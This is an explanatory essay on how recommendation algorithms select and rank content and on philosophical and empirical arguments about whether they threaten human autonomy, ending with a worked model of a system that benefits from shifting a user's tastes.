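# Recommendation algorithms, everyday choice and human autonomy

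## How recommender systems choose, and what autonomy means

A recommender system is software that selects and orders the items a person sees from a much larger set. These systems fill the feeds of Facebook, Instagram, X and TikTok, choose the next video on YouTube, arrange the films on a Netflix home page and suggest products on Amazon, which introduced the first large, widely known recommender system in the late 1990s. Most use records of past behaviour to predict what a given person will click, watch to the end or buy, and put the most likely items at the top.

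Billions of people now make small choices from algorithmic recommendations every day, which may affect their autonomy, meaning their ability to govern their own choices. A system that adjusts to people's reactions and then determines what they react to next could gradually change what they want. It could also help them find what they already wanted. Philosophers, computer scientists, economists and psychologists have looked for both effects. Judging their findings requires some understanding of how recommendations are made and what would count as a loss of autonomy.

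### From a billion items to ten

Companies keep many details of their recommender systems secret, but the general design is public. Thorburn, Bengani and Stray (2022), in *How Platform Recommenders Work*, reconstructed it from company blogs, papers by platform employees, journalism and leaked documents, and found the same four stages on nearly every platform. Neidhardt (2026), in *Beyond Personalization*, a lecture at TU Wien, gives round numbers for how a system narrows the options, from a billion items at the start to about a thousand after the first selection, a hundred after ranking and about ten on the screen.

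The first step is moderation, in which automated filters remove or flag items that break the law or the platform's rules, such as pirated films or health misinformation. Moderation mostly treats all users alike, unlike the later steps, which differ from person to person.

Candidate generation then cuts the remaining pool to a few hundred items that might interest the user. Where people follow accounts, the candidates may simply be recent posts from those accounts. A service without followers, such as Netflix, has to search the whole catalogue. Platforms often do this with a smaller, cruder version of the model they use later, which needs little enough computing power to run on every item. In *A Code-Level Audit of X*, Bekavac and Mayer (2026) traced this step through the code that X published in 2025. For each visit to the main feed, the software gathers about 1,700 posts, partly from accounts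 the user follows and partly from about 35 other sources.

In the ranking stage, a model that needs more computation scores every candidate, and the software sorts them by score. Re-ranking then adjusts the list as a whole, because ten excellent items can make a poor list if they all cover the same dispute. Instagram's Explore page, for example, lowers the score of successive posts by one author. According to the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025), the reason is commercial, since monotony may hold attention today but reduces engagement over the long run. A separate system inserts the advertisements.

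### Predicting taste from other people's behaviour

The predictions grew out of collaborative filtering, a technique that uses many people's behaviour to guess what one person will like. An invented table of star ratings illustrates the idea.

| | Slapstick film | Science documentary | Comic science series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mina | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Tom | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Ines | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Dev | 5 | ? | 3 |

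The simplest way for the service to decide whether to offer Dev the documentary is to find his neighbours, the people whose ratings resemble his. Mina gave the same ratings as Dev to both programmes he has rated, and she gave the documentary one star, so the system predicts that Dev would also give it one star and shows him something else.

Matrix factorisation reaches the same answer in a different way. Suppose that each programme has two hidden qualities, comedy and science. The film is all comedy (1, 0), the documentary is all science (0, 1), and the series is half of each (½, ½). Each person also has two numbers, which show how much they like each quality. The predicted rating is found by multiplying each of the person's numbers by the programme's matching number and adding the results. Dev gave the film five stars, so his liking for comedy is 5. He gave the series three stars, so his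 liking for science must be 1, since ½ × 5 + ½ × 1 = 3. His predicted rating for the documentary is therefore 0 × 5 + 1 × 1, or one star.

The software learns the hidden numbers without being given labels such as "comedy" and "science". It compares its predictions with the ratings it already has, adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce the errors, and repeats this many times. A penalty on large numbers helps keep it from fitting chance patterns in a few ratings. *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems* (Koren, Bell and Volinsky, 2009) describes models with 20 to 100 hidden qualities. In 2006, Netflix had offered a million dollars for a better way to predict its customers' ratings and published 100 million of them for the purpose. When Koren and his co-authors, who took part with winning entries, factorised those ratings, the strongest hidden quality ran from lowbrow comedy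 and horror at one end to serious drama with strong female leads at the other, even though the method had used no information about genre.

Ratings are scarce, however, because few people bother to give them. Platforms therefore turned to implicit signals, such as what a person bought, watched, skipped or lingered over. Engineers at YouTube explained in 2016 that they trained their model on completed views rather than thumbs-up ratings because they had orders of magnitude more views to learn from. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan (2023) estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of reactions to over half a million videos.

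Basic matrix factorisation reduces a user's record to a short list of numbers and discards the order of events, but newer systems keep the order. In the notes to its latest published code, X (2026) describes a transformer, the kind of neural network behind language models, that takes in the sequence of posts a user has liked, answered and shared and predicts 15 possible reactions to each candidate post. The company reports that it has removed every hand-designed feature. *RecoGEM* (2026) describes generative recommenders, which encode a user's recent actions and long-term interests together and then produce the identifiers of the items to recommend piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces words. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), most deployments use such a model only to generate candidates, but some use it to replace the whole sequence of retrieval and ranking.

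Recommender systems predict individual behavior imprecisely. Narayanan noted in 2023 that users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. The predictions are still useful because a small advantage in each guess adds up across millions of people. They also rely on other people's behavior. The system never shows Dev the documentary because of how Mina responded to it.

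### The value model

A model that predicts likes, comments and viewing time still has to turn several predictions into one order. Platforms do this with a value model, the weighted sum of predictions by which a feed scores each item for each user. Thorburn and his co-authors published a simplified version, which Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, a philosophical article on authenticity, reproduces with its weights:

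Value = 1 × P(like) + 3 × P(comment) + 10 × P(share) + 4 × (expected dwell time) − 6 × P(fake account) − 7 × P(low-quality news) − 10 × P(clickbait)

P is the predicted probability, and dwell time is the time a person spends looking at the item. In an invented example, post A is a friend's thoughtful account of changing careers, and post B is a heated argument under a teasing headline. Neither comes from a fake account or a poor news source, so the terms for those do not apply.

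| Term and weight | Post A: prediction | Post A: points | Post B: prediction | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like, 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Comment, 3 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Share, 10 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Dwell time, 4 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.8 | 3.20 |
| Clickbait, −10 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.00 |
| **Score** | | **2.36** | | **3.05** |

The system ranks B first, despite the penalty and although B is only a quarter as likely as A to earn a like. It would do so even if the user, asked that evening, said she would rather have seen A, because the formula has no term for that answer. Better prediction would not help, because the ranking would be the same even if every number in the table were exactly right. Changing the weights could reverse the ranking. If dwell time had a weight of 1 instead of 4, A would win by 0.86 to 0.65, with the same user and the same posts.

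People at the company set and revise those weights, or the target that software tunes them to meet. Narayanan recounts from leaked documents that in 2018 Facebook counted a reshare as worth 30 likes, apparently to promote posts that might spread. It then found that widely spreading posts were more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and by 2020 it had cut the figure to 1.5. Comments kept a high weight, which Narayanan suspects continued to favour divisive posts, though he had no later documents to check this. Outsiders can rarely follow such changes. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's published 2025 code has places for 30 weights, but all are set to zero and the real values are stored elsewhere.

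Platform employees dispute that ranking is all about engagement, meaning measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. In a Lawfare essay, a group that includes people working on Instagram's policies points out that ranking also draws on user surveys, freshness and relevance. They have an interest in saying so, but the published formula partly supports them, since three of its seven terms are penalties for poor quality. Engagement predictions are still the core of the ranking, and such penalties adjust them.

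### What different services count as success

Engagement is a proxy for something a company cares about more, usually revenue, and businesses measure it in different ways. YouTube ranked videos by expected clicks until 2012. Creators responded with lurid thumbnails, and the company switched to expected viewing time, so a click now counts for little if the viewer soon leaves. TikTok treats watching a video to the end as a strong signal. *TGR* (2026) describes an industrial recommender whose target feedback, for a whole list of items at once, is watch time, time in the app, completion and satisfaction.

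Netflix sells subscriptions, so an hour of viewing matters to it mainly as a sign that the member will stay. When it rented DVDs by mail, it tried to predict star ratings. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015), written by two people then at Netflix, reports that the company moved away from this once it could observe what people streamed, and came to judge new algorithms by retention and medium-term viewing. A social network funded by advertising also needs people to come back, but each extra minute they spend there gives it more ad space to sell. News may be funded by subscriptions or advertising, depending on who distributes it. Feeds that mix news with other content generally rank it by predicted engagement and take little account of whether it is true.

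A shop has a simpler goal, which is to make a sale. Buying costs money and usually takes some thought, so a purchase is better evidence of what a person wants than a glance is. Yet the shop may also prefer the product with the larger margin, or the one whose maker paid for the position, and the customer shares neither preference. The weakness of behavioural targets is clearest in advertising. Narayanan explains that advertisements with pictures of earwax and toenail fungus persist because so few people click on any advertisement that one click in a thousand looks like success. The data don't record that some of the other 999 people were revolted.

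### What people do and what they say they want

Economists call the wants they infer from behaviour revealed preferences, and the wants people report when asked stated preferences. Recommender systems rely overwhelmingly on revealed preferences. The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that inferring wants from behaviour is unreliable, because an observer who sees a smoker light up cannot tell whether he is enjoying a reward or despising himself for having bought another packet. Brown applies the point to someone who watches a video for twelve seconds. She may like such videos, but she may also have watched because it caught her eye, though she thinks it a waste of time, or in order to hate it, or because her husband had started talking to her. A system that has only the twelve seconds as evidence will treat all these cases alike and recommend more such videos. An item's position also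 makes behaviour harder to interpret, because people pay most attention to whatever the system has placed at the top.

Narayanan imagines a Facebook engineer raising a serious objection to a proposal to show people more work-related posts during office hours. The engineer asks what right the company has to decide that, since people may secretly want to waste time at work, and says that if they really want something else, the data will show it. Stated preferences do have faults. People rarely answer surveys, misjudge what they will enjoy, and describe themselves as they would like to be. Someone who claims to want documentaries but watches slapstick every night may lack willpower or may be flattering himself. But the data can't settle what people really want, because a feed records what they did with the items it offered, not their regrets or what they would have picked from a different list.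 A gap between what people say they want and what they choose is a reason to look further, but it doesn't by itself prove that the stated preference is the real one.

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers commonly name three conditions for autonomy. A person needs adequate options, because someone with only one option does not govern her choice. She needs to be able to reflect, which takes time, information and presence of mind. And she needs motives that she can, on reflection, endorse as her own. This last condition involves second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, such as wanting not to want another video. This condition is also why manipulation is a concern, since manipulation is influence that bypasses a person's deliberation.

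Recommendation affects each condition, and not always for the worse. In the case of options, a good filter can widen the range a person actually considers, because nobody can look through a billion items. Netflix found that a typical member gives up after 60 to 90 seconds, having looked at 10 to 20 titles, and Instagram reported that in 2016, before it ranked posts, users missed 70 per cent of what their feeds contained. It is therefore more useful to compare the ten items on a user's screen with what she would have found by other means, such as a chronological feed, a search box or a friend's advice, than with the whole catalogue.

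Reflection and endorsement are harder to compare in this way. People can swipe or pause without deliberating, so a system that relies on these signals will respond to habits its user may dislike. But a recommendation can also introduce her to a kind of music she comes to love, and a change in taste does not harm her if she is glad of it and could have rejected it. A preference shift is a change in what a person wants caused by what the system showed her. Its significance for autonomy depends on how it came about and how she regards it once she knows about it.

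Being autonomous also differs from feeling autonomous. A man may scroll for an hour without feeling any pressure, unaware that a subject he used to care about has dropped out of his feed. A woman who has set her phone to lock after an hour may feel thwarted when it does, even though the lock carries out her own considered decision. He would score higher than she would on a questionnaire about felt autonomy. Feelings are still evidence, since people who feel pushed often are, but judging autonomy also requires examining the options and how the influence worked.

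The feeling of autonomy has its own consequences, which psychologists explain with self-determination theory. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began to develop this theory in the 1970s. It holds that people thrive and stay motivated when they satisfy three basic needs: autonomy, competence (the sense of being effective at what one does) and relatedness (closeness to others). Autonomy here means the sense that one's actions come from oneself, so it is closer to the feeling than to the philosophers' conditions. When people have both autonomy and competence, the theory predicts intrinsic motivation, which means doing something for its own sake rather than for a reward.

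A recommender may weaken a person's sense that her choices are her own, and programs that write and paint raise a newer worry, that they may weaken her sense of competence. A program that produces a better picture in seconds doesn't manipulate a painter or reduce her options. But people judge their ability partly by comparing it with that of others, which psychologists call social comparison, and if she now feels less able, she may paint less or stop. If she uses the program herself, she may also wonder how much of the result is her work. According to the theory, all of these leave a psychological need less satisfied and affect motivation in similar ways, though experiments are needed to show whether this happens in practice.

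### What each kind of evidence can show

Researchers have studied these questions with very different methods, and their results often conflict. *A survey on the impact of AI-based recommenders on human behaviours* (Pappalardo, Ferragina and colleagues, 2024) sorts 144 articles by whether the data came from real people or a simulation, and by whether the researchers compared groups that received different recommendations. Knowing how a study is classified makes much of the disagreement easier to understand.

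Philosophical argument can establish what would count as a wrong and expose bad inferences about what people want from how they behave, but it can't show how often the wrong happens. Mathematical models and simulations show what follows if people's tastes respond in some assumed way to what they are shown. Other researchers can rerun them and vary one assumption at a time, which no live platform allows. However, the results are only as reliable as the assumption about taste, which is usually what is in dispute.

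The textbook *Recommender Systems* (2023) describes laboratory experiments that assign people at random to different versions of a recommender, often a prototype. Random assignment lets researchers attribute differences between the groups to the version each group used. But the setting is artificial, and people's behavior during an hour with a strange interface and small stakes may be a poor guide to their behavior over years with a familiar one. Field experiments use random assignment with real users on real services. Companies run them constantly but publish few. People in the comparison group also talk to, buy from and read people in the other group, so the version being tested can affect both groups. Many field experiments also end too early to detect long-term effects. Facebook once found that more notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

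Audits test a live system from outside, using automated accounts or data that users donate. They are the best source on what platforms actually show people, and they don't need the company's consent. Bekavac and Mayer observe that audits can reveal how a system behaves but not why, and that published code only partly fills this gap. In X's release, they found 13 places where the code referred to a model, list or setting that the company had withheld. Automated accounts also have no preferences, so audits that use them can't reveal what people want.

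Viewing records alone cannot show whether a recommender system has changed a user's preferences. A user who watches more cooking videos in June than in January may have acquired a taste for them, the system may have started recommending videos that suit a taste she already had, or her feed may have offered little else. To distinguish these cases, researchers need a measure of what she wants that does not depend on the feed, such as her choices from a neutral list, but few studies have one.

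Researchers can use surveys to ask people directly about regret, self-control and the feeling of being in charge. Studies that offer people money to give up a service, or let them commit to limits in advance, attach real consequences to their answers. Both methods capture what people think of their own habits, with all the faults of stated preferences, but neither shows by itself that the recommender is the cause. Trials of user controls and studies of legal rules come closest to the practical question of whether anything helps. The main problem in these studies is self-selection. People who look for a setting are seldom those who need it most, so a control can work well for its users without helping the average user.

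## Philosophical arguments about recommendation and autonomy

The term "recommender systems" dates from 1997, when Paul Resnick and Hal Varian edited a group of articles about software that helps people find things in large collections. A blog post from 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, argues that the term has affected how people judge the software, because it suggests helpful advice rather than influence over what people want.

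Critics who think this influence threatens autonomy argue that feeds work against people's considered wishes, manipulate people, hide options, or create the wants they then satisfy. Each of these four arguments has at least one premise that philosophy alone can't establish, so a reader can accept the reasoning and still doubt the conclusion.

### Considered wishes

In 1971 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used second-order desires, which are desires about one's own desires, to argue that a person's will is his own when he acts on the desire he wants to act on. An unwilling addict takes the drug while wishing he did not crave it, which makes him, in Frankfurt's words, a "passive bystander to the forces that move him". Brown gives the milder case of a lawyer who entered the profession to please her parents and goes to work every day wishing she were a painter. Nobody forces her to go, but she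 doesn't endorse the desire she acts on.

Brown combines this idea with Sen's point that an observer cannot tell what people want just by watching what they do. The resulting argument about feeds runs as follows:

1. People govern their lives more fully when they act on desires they endorse on reflection.
2. Feeds choose what to show mainly from clicks, pauses and other behaviour.
3. Such behaviour is poor evidence of which desires a person endorses.
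4. Feeds therefore tend to frustrate people's second-order desires.

Brown says feeds do this "by design", because of the kind of evidence they use. He borrows an example from the philosophers Nick Schuster and Seth Lazar, in which someone clicks on a headline about what a 1990s star looks like now but wishes they were not the kind of person who clicks on it.

The conclusion doesn't quite follow from the premises. If clicks were no evidence of endorsed desires, a feed built on them would satisfy those desires about as often as it frustrated them. A chronological feed isn't based on second-order desires either. The argument is stronger if clicks are good evidence of impulses, because a system that ranks by clicks will then favour the impulse whenever it conflicts with the considered wish. How much this matters depends on how often the two conflict. Someone who watches a video about making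 dumplings usually has no opinion about whether she wants to want it, so her click may be all the evidence needed.

Other philosophers doubt that second-order desires deserve so much authority. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, repeats the long-standing objection to Frankfurt that upbringing can shape a person's desires at every level. The standard example is a wife who has learned to put her husband's wishes before her own and sincerely approves of doing so. Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, point to a regress. If a person endorses a desire, one can ask how she came to endorse it, whether her grounds for doing so were really her own, and so on without end.

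Graff offers a more usable test, which is whether a person's choices fit her longer-term commitments. He takes this from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that an autonomous person is part author of his own life. Suppose Alice, who uses a social network, has decided to spend her free evenings learning French. One night at a concert makes no difference to her autonomy, but if she repeatedly spends her evenings on whatever the feed has brought to mind, she does less to shape that part of her life. She can also give up French without losing autonomy, provided she does so knowingly. Commitments like hers are easier to study than second-order desires, because people can state them in advance and researchers can track whether people keep or change them.

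Brown also thinks recommendations can help people become themselves. He cites Ellie House, a BBC journalist who realised she was bisexual after Netflix offered her more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". People have always learned about themselves partly from others. A mother, for example, may ask a son who wants to be an oncologist how he would feel about breaking bad news several times a month. A feed can prompt similar reflection, and it draws on behaviour that a person may never have mentioned to her family.

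The philosopher Casey Doyle objects that people who rely on an algorithm to learn what they think or feel give up responsibility for making up their own minds. Brown replies that the software's suggestions raised a question for House, which she answered herself instead of deferring to the software. He admits, however, that people can easily misread a feed. He imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who keeps seeing posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must behave like a conservative, and sees less of her relatives as a result. But she may be seeing the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslim residents.

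House's story is also a problem for the argument from endorsement. A feed that served only the desires she already endorsed would probably never have shown her the playlist. Brown sees this tension and suggests that systems could tell users what patterns they have found and ask whether to show more of the same. But if people can come to endorse new desires because of what they see, a feed can't serve them well just by following the wishes they have already expressed.

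### Hidden influence

Someone can also lose control of a choice because another party interferes with how she makes it. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if the person is unaware of it and could not easily discover it. Persuasion offers people reasons and coercion takes away their alternatives, but both are done openly.

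Susser and colleagues illustrate the difference with medical advertising. A doctor who puts her contact details on a health website manipulates nobody, but a psychiatrist would be manipulating people if he used data to target advertisements at those who were probably depressed, at the hours when they were likely to feel worst. Susser and colleagues hold that he would harm these people's autonomy even though some might benefit from seeing him, because the harm lies in how they came to decide. They accept that a large enough benefit could sometimes justify this harm.

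Klenk and Hancock, who wrote in reply, set out the argument in this form:

1. Online technologies influence their users.
2. The influence is manipulative.
3. Manipulative influence undermines autonomy.
4. Online technologies therefore undermine autonomy.

Klenk and Hancock accept that the influence exists but deny that manipulation always undermines autonomy. In their counterexample, an app called Breakthrough reminds a user named Cordula of her goals, shows her where social expectations may have affected her choices and prompts her to reconsider them. She drops several old friends, trains for a triathlon and endorses every step. Klenk and Hancock think that she is autonomous, yet have a "nagging sense" that the app has manipulated her. The example isn't decisive, because Breakthrough is open about its purpose and encourages reflection, so it doesn't manipulate her under the definition they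 are attacking. Their practical advice doesn't depend on the example, however. They say that researchers who want to show that a technology reduces autonomy should test for the loss directly.

The claim that recommenders manipulate owes much to the legal scholar Karen Yeung. She builds on Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's idea of a nudge, a way of presenting choices that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding anything or greatly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the cake is nudging its customers. Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, argues that ranking and recommendation are a much more powerful kind of nudge. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, including ambulances, with Google Maps, which responds to each driver and works out a new route if they ignore an instruction. A hypernudge is a nudge that software keeps adjusting, using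 both the person's own reactions and trends across the population, and one company can apply it to millions of people at once.

An influence can be powerful and personalised without being manipulative. Most drivers who use Google Maps want to get where they are going, and the app helps them do it. Similarly, a row of thrillers on the home page of someone who likes thrillers exploits no weakness.

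The charge is more plausible when a system responds to a person's state of mind. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on internal Facebook documents describing an alleged ability to detect when teenagers felt insecure from their activity on the platform. The listed states included "stressed", "defeated" and "useless". Facebook said it had never used the information to target advertisements at teenagers, but Susser and colleagues note that it did not deny being able to. The episode shows that a platform could target people's weaknesses, but not how often ordinary recommendations do so.

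Whether the influence is hidden is also debatable. Most users know that software arranges their feeds, but few could find out why a particular post appeared. Yeung doubts that notices and consent forms solve this, and cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person encounters would take 244 hours a year. She adds that agreeing to share data is different from agreeing to be deceived. Klenk, in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the requirement of secrecy altogether because manipulation is sometimes overt; a guilt trip, for example, may work on someone who recognises it.

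### Manipulation without a manipulator

The definition also requires an intention, which is hard to find in a recommender. In Graff's main example, Alice scrolls through photographs of friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The software has learned that people like her click on concert advertisements after seeing party photographs, but nobody decided to make her feel inadequate.

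Graff considers whether the company, its employees or the algorithm could have intended to manipulate Alice. Philosophers disagree about whether a company can have intentions of its own, and a general wish to raise revenue isn't an intention to manipulate. The employees may each have worked on a small part of the system without foreseeing the result. Attributing intentions to the algorithm is even more controversial. But if manipulation doesn't require intention, some innocent people seem to count as manipulators. If Alice's friend Brandon happened to invite her to the concert at the same low moment, she might accept for the same bad reasons, but he would not have manipulated her.

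Graff discusses a proposal by the philosopher Jessica Pepp and her colleagues that would separate the two cases. They suggest that an influence is manipulative only if its effect on people helps explain why it occurs. Brandon's message does not meet this condition, because he would have sent it whatever Alice's mood. Her feed does, because clicks on similar feeds helped shape it. Similarly, a bee orchid resembles a female bee because the resemblance attracts males, although the flower intends nothing. *Can Machines Manipulate Us?*, a short essay defending an intention-free concept of manipulation, concludes that the algorithm itself can be the manipulator. But Pepp and her colleagues offer only a necessary condition. A good teacher also keeps the explanations that work on her pupils, so something further must distinguish bad influence from good.

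Klenk's *Rethinking Manipulation* proposes an "indifference view", according to which manipulators choose their means of influence without aiming to reveal reasons to the other person. A system that ranks by viewing time fits this description well, since it shows whatever holds attention, whether or not the viewer has any reason to watch. But a catchy chorus or a joke might fit it too, and few people would call those manipulative.

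Graff avoids the dispute by treating the wrong as a kind of negligence. A company acts wrongly if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and could avoid doing so. Someone who exposes tenants to asbestos has wronged them whatever he intended, and even if nobody can prove that the exposure caused a particular cancer.

 

Thomas Nys and Bart Engelen have objected that accidental features of everyday life lead people away from rational choice anyway. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that curated feeds add to the ordinary risks because they target individual weaknesses. He accepts that his case depends on people generally being better able to govern their choices when they aren't using such feeds. This makes his version the easiest to test, since it requires comparing two groups of users rather than establishing what a company intended. He acknowledges that his evidence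 consists mostly of illustrations.

### Whether an unseen item is an option

Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. He imagined a man trapped in a pit with enough food to survive, who can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. The man has many choices but none that matters, so what he lacks is variety and significance. Applied to recommendation, the argument is this:

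1. Autonomy requires an adequate range of options.
2. An item that a person will never come across is not a real option for her.
3. Recommenders largely determine what she comes across.
4. They can therefore leave her with too few real options, however large the catalogue.

Yeung cites a 2015 report that the average Facebook user had access to about 1,500 posts a day but looked at 300. People who search Google can read hundreds of thousands of results but seldom go beyond the second page. *Behind the Paper*, an essay on the "autonomy paradox", observes that people's behaviour has become remarkably predictable even though platforms remove no options. However, predictability alone is weak evidence of lost autonomy, since a vegetarian is no less autonomous because a waiter can predict what she will not order.

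The premise that people can't choose items they aren't shown is true of only some items. A film that a viewer has heard of remains an option even if it never appears on her home page, because she can search for it by title. But if she isn't shown an advertisement for a job and has no idea that the job exists, she won't know to search for it. Even then, missing something can't be enough to reduce her autonomy, because someone who reads 300 of 1,500 posts will miss 1,200 however they are ordered.

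There is also no neutral order to serve as the standard. A chronological feed favours people who post often, a bestseller list favours what is already popular, and an unfiltered catalogue favours whoever has time to search it. Thaler and Sunstein make the same point about cafeterias, which have to arrange the food in some order. Machidon (2025), a severe critic of recommenders, grants in *Beyond Algorethics* that chronological feeds struggle with the amount of material now available. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* notes that many studies find recommenders amplifying some genres and creators over others, but that these studies do not explain what appropriate curation would be.

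This is a good reply to anyone who objects to ranking as such, but it doesn't justify any particular ranking. A bookseller who fills the front table with books that publishers paid him to display can't defend himself by saying that every table must hold some books. The argument from options is also stronger in some areas than in others. People constantly reduce each other's options without doing wrong, as when one drinker takes the last seat at a bar, and losing one video is about as serious. Losing sight of most jobs, potential partners or sources of news would be much closer to Raz's pit, especially if people had no other way to find them.

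Friends, critics and radio presenters also narrow what people consider, and few philosophers regard them as a threat to autonomy. Brown points out that people choose books, neighbourhoods and careers on the advice of others, and that such advice helps make them who they are. But he also notes that most feeds don't give reasons for their recommendations. If his partner asks whether to accept a job, "you should" is less useful than "you should, because you would be a good manager", since she can weigh the reason and reject it. People can also learn a critic's tastes and allow for them. A recommender's advice would be more like a friend's if users could assess it in the same ways.

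A person may sensibly let someone or something else choose for them. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon, whom Susser and colleagues quote, wanted to choose his own furniture even if a decorator would do it better, because he wanted his home to reflect his own taste. But someone who doesn't care about furniture exercises her autonomy when she hires the decorator and spends the time on something she does care about. So does a cook who puts on an automatic playlist so that he can concentrate on cooking. Delegation exercises autonomy only if people choose to delegate, have some idea what the delegate is trying to achieve, and can take the choice back. The cook meets all three conditions, but a viewer who watches a fourth episode because it started automatically may not.

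### Wants that the system helped to create

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster examined preferences that adjust to what people can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. He now has everything he wants, but that is no evidence that he is well off. Elster called such preferences adaptive, and critics have a similar argument about recommendation:

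1. Satisfying a want is weak evidence of benefit if the system that satisfies it also produced it.
2. Recommenders help produce the wants they satisfy.
3. People's satisfaction with recommendations is therefore weak evidence that the recommendations benefit them.

The comparison with the fox is inexact because he turns against something he cannot reach, whereas a user comes to like something in front of her and can still search for alternatives. Her case may be closer to learning, which Elster distinguished from adaptation. Someone who grows to love opera by hearing it has learned something about opera and about herself. Elster suggested that the two can be told apart because adaptive preferences, unlike learned ones, tend to reverse when the person's circumstances change back.

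Defenders of recommendation can also reply that all taste is socially formed. People acquire their wants from parents, schools, friends and the music they heard as teenagers. If an outside origin discredited a want, it would discredit every want. Susser and colleagues themselves reject the idea that an autonomous person is free of social influence, since society supplies the options people choose from and teaches them what choosing independently means. The reply succeeds against any version of the argument that relies only on where a want came from.

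Critics must then explain which origins of a desire are bad. Some philosophers ask whether a person formed the desire under conditions that allowed her to reflect. Others rule out certain desires because of their content, such as a wish to sell oneself into slavery, but this is of little help with ordinary desires like wanting to watch cooking videos. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) focuses mainly on whether a person currently has meaningful options, understands the consequences, can refuse or leave, and can still revise her aims.

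An important difference between recommenders and parents or schools is that the same software influences what users want, measures their response and counts that response as success. A system that made its users' tastes narrower and easier to satisfy would appear to be improving by its own measurements. Formal models can show when an optimiser would have an incentive to do this.

This circularity adds to a more general problem with the usual case for recommenders. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) observe that researchers commonly describe these systems as estimating people's preferences and using them to recommend good items. The description contains a moral justification, that recommenders make people better off by giving them what they prefer, which Khosrowi and Beck call "severely undertheorized and defective". They argue that the field relies on economic theories that decades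 of behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted, and has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Without one, nobody can say whether the data contain information about the preferences that matter to welfare.

If they are right, a common argument that recommenders benefit people fails, but it doesn't follow that recommenders harm them. A viewer may value one for a simpler reason, such as finding a film in a minute instead of an hour. The gap may not be permanent, either. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) considers suggestions of places to visit, where a bad suggestion means a wasted journey. It proposes that when a benefit is doubtful, the system should either make no suggestion and let the user choose for herself, or suggest something less likely to disappoint. This rule still needs a measure of benefit that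 doesn't simply repeat her past choices.

### The facts on which the arguments depend

The argument from endorsement depends on how often people later reject what they chose from a recommendation feed, and whether they do so more often than with a chronological feed or a search box. Surveys of regret give some evidence of how often this happens. Comparing the systems requires studies in which people use different ones, preferably after stating what they hope to spend their time on.

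The important evidence about manipulation concerns how an influence works. Experimenters can change a ranking, see whether people's choices change with it, and then tell some participants what was done. If the effect disappears once people know, the influence depended largely on secrecy. If it persists, participants may have had good reasons for their choices or may be unable to resist the influence, and only further questions can distinguish these explanations. Evidence that a system singles out people at vulnerable moments would support a charge of manipulation more directly.

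Audits and field experiments can measure the range of items people encounter, which is the main factual issue in the argument from options. That range matters only compared with what the same people would otherwise have found and what they know how to look for. A narrower range is also less serious for songs than for jobs.

To show that a system created a preference, researchers need to measure people's preferences outside the feed, before and after they use it. Following Elster's distinction, researchers could also track these people for longer to see whether the new taste lasts after the recommendations stop. They could then tell them how the taste arose and ask whether they are still glad to have it.

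## Mathematical models of systems that change the preferences they serve

If a company judges its recommender by clicks over many visits, the software can improve its results by finding items that suit the user or by changing the user's tastes to suit the items. Computer scientists and economists have built models to find out when changing tastes increases clicks. Nearly all of these models use simulated people with assumed reactions, so they show what is possible, not how often real services change what their users want.

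### Ten rounds with two genres

Suppose a service shows a user one video in each of ten rounds, choosing from genre A or genre B each time. She clicks on A with probability 0.6, whatever she has seen before. She clicks on B with probability 0.4 at first, but her taste for it grows each time the service shows it to her, raising the probability by 0.1, up to 0.9.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
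|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A: expected clicks so far | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.6 | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| Always B: chance of a click | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Always B: expected clicks so far | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 7.5 |

Over ten rounds, always showing A earns 6.0 clicks and always showing B earns 7.5. B earns fewer clicks than A at first, matches it after five rounds and is ahead from the sixth. Software that maximises the next click will therefore choose A, while software that maximises clicks over the ten rounds will choose B.

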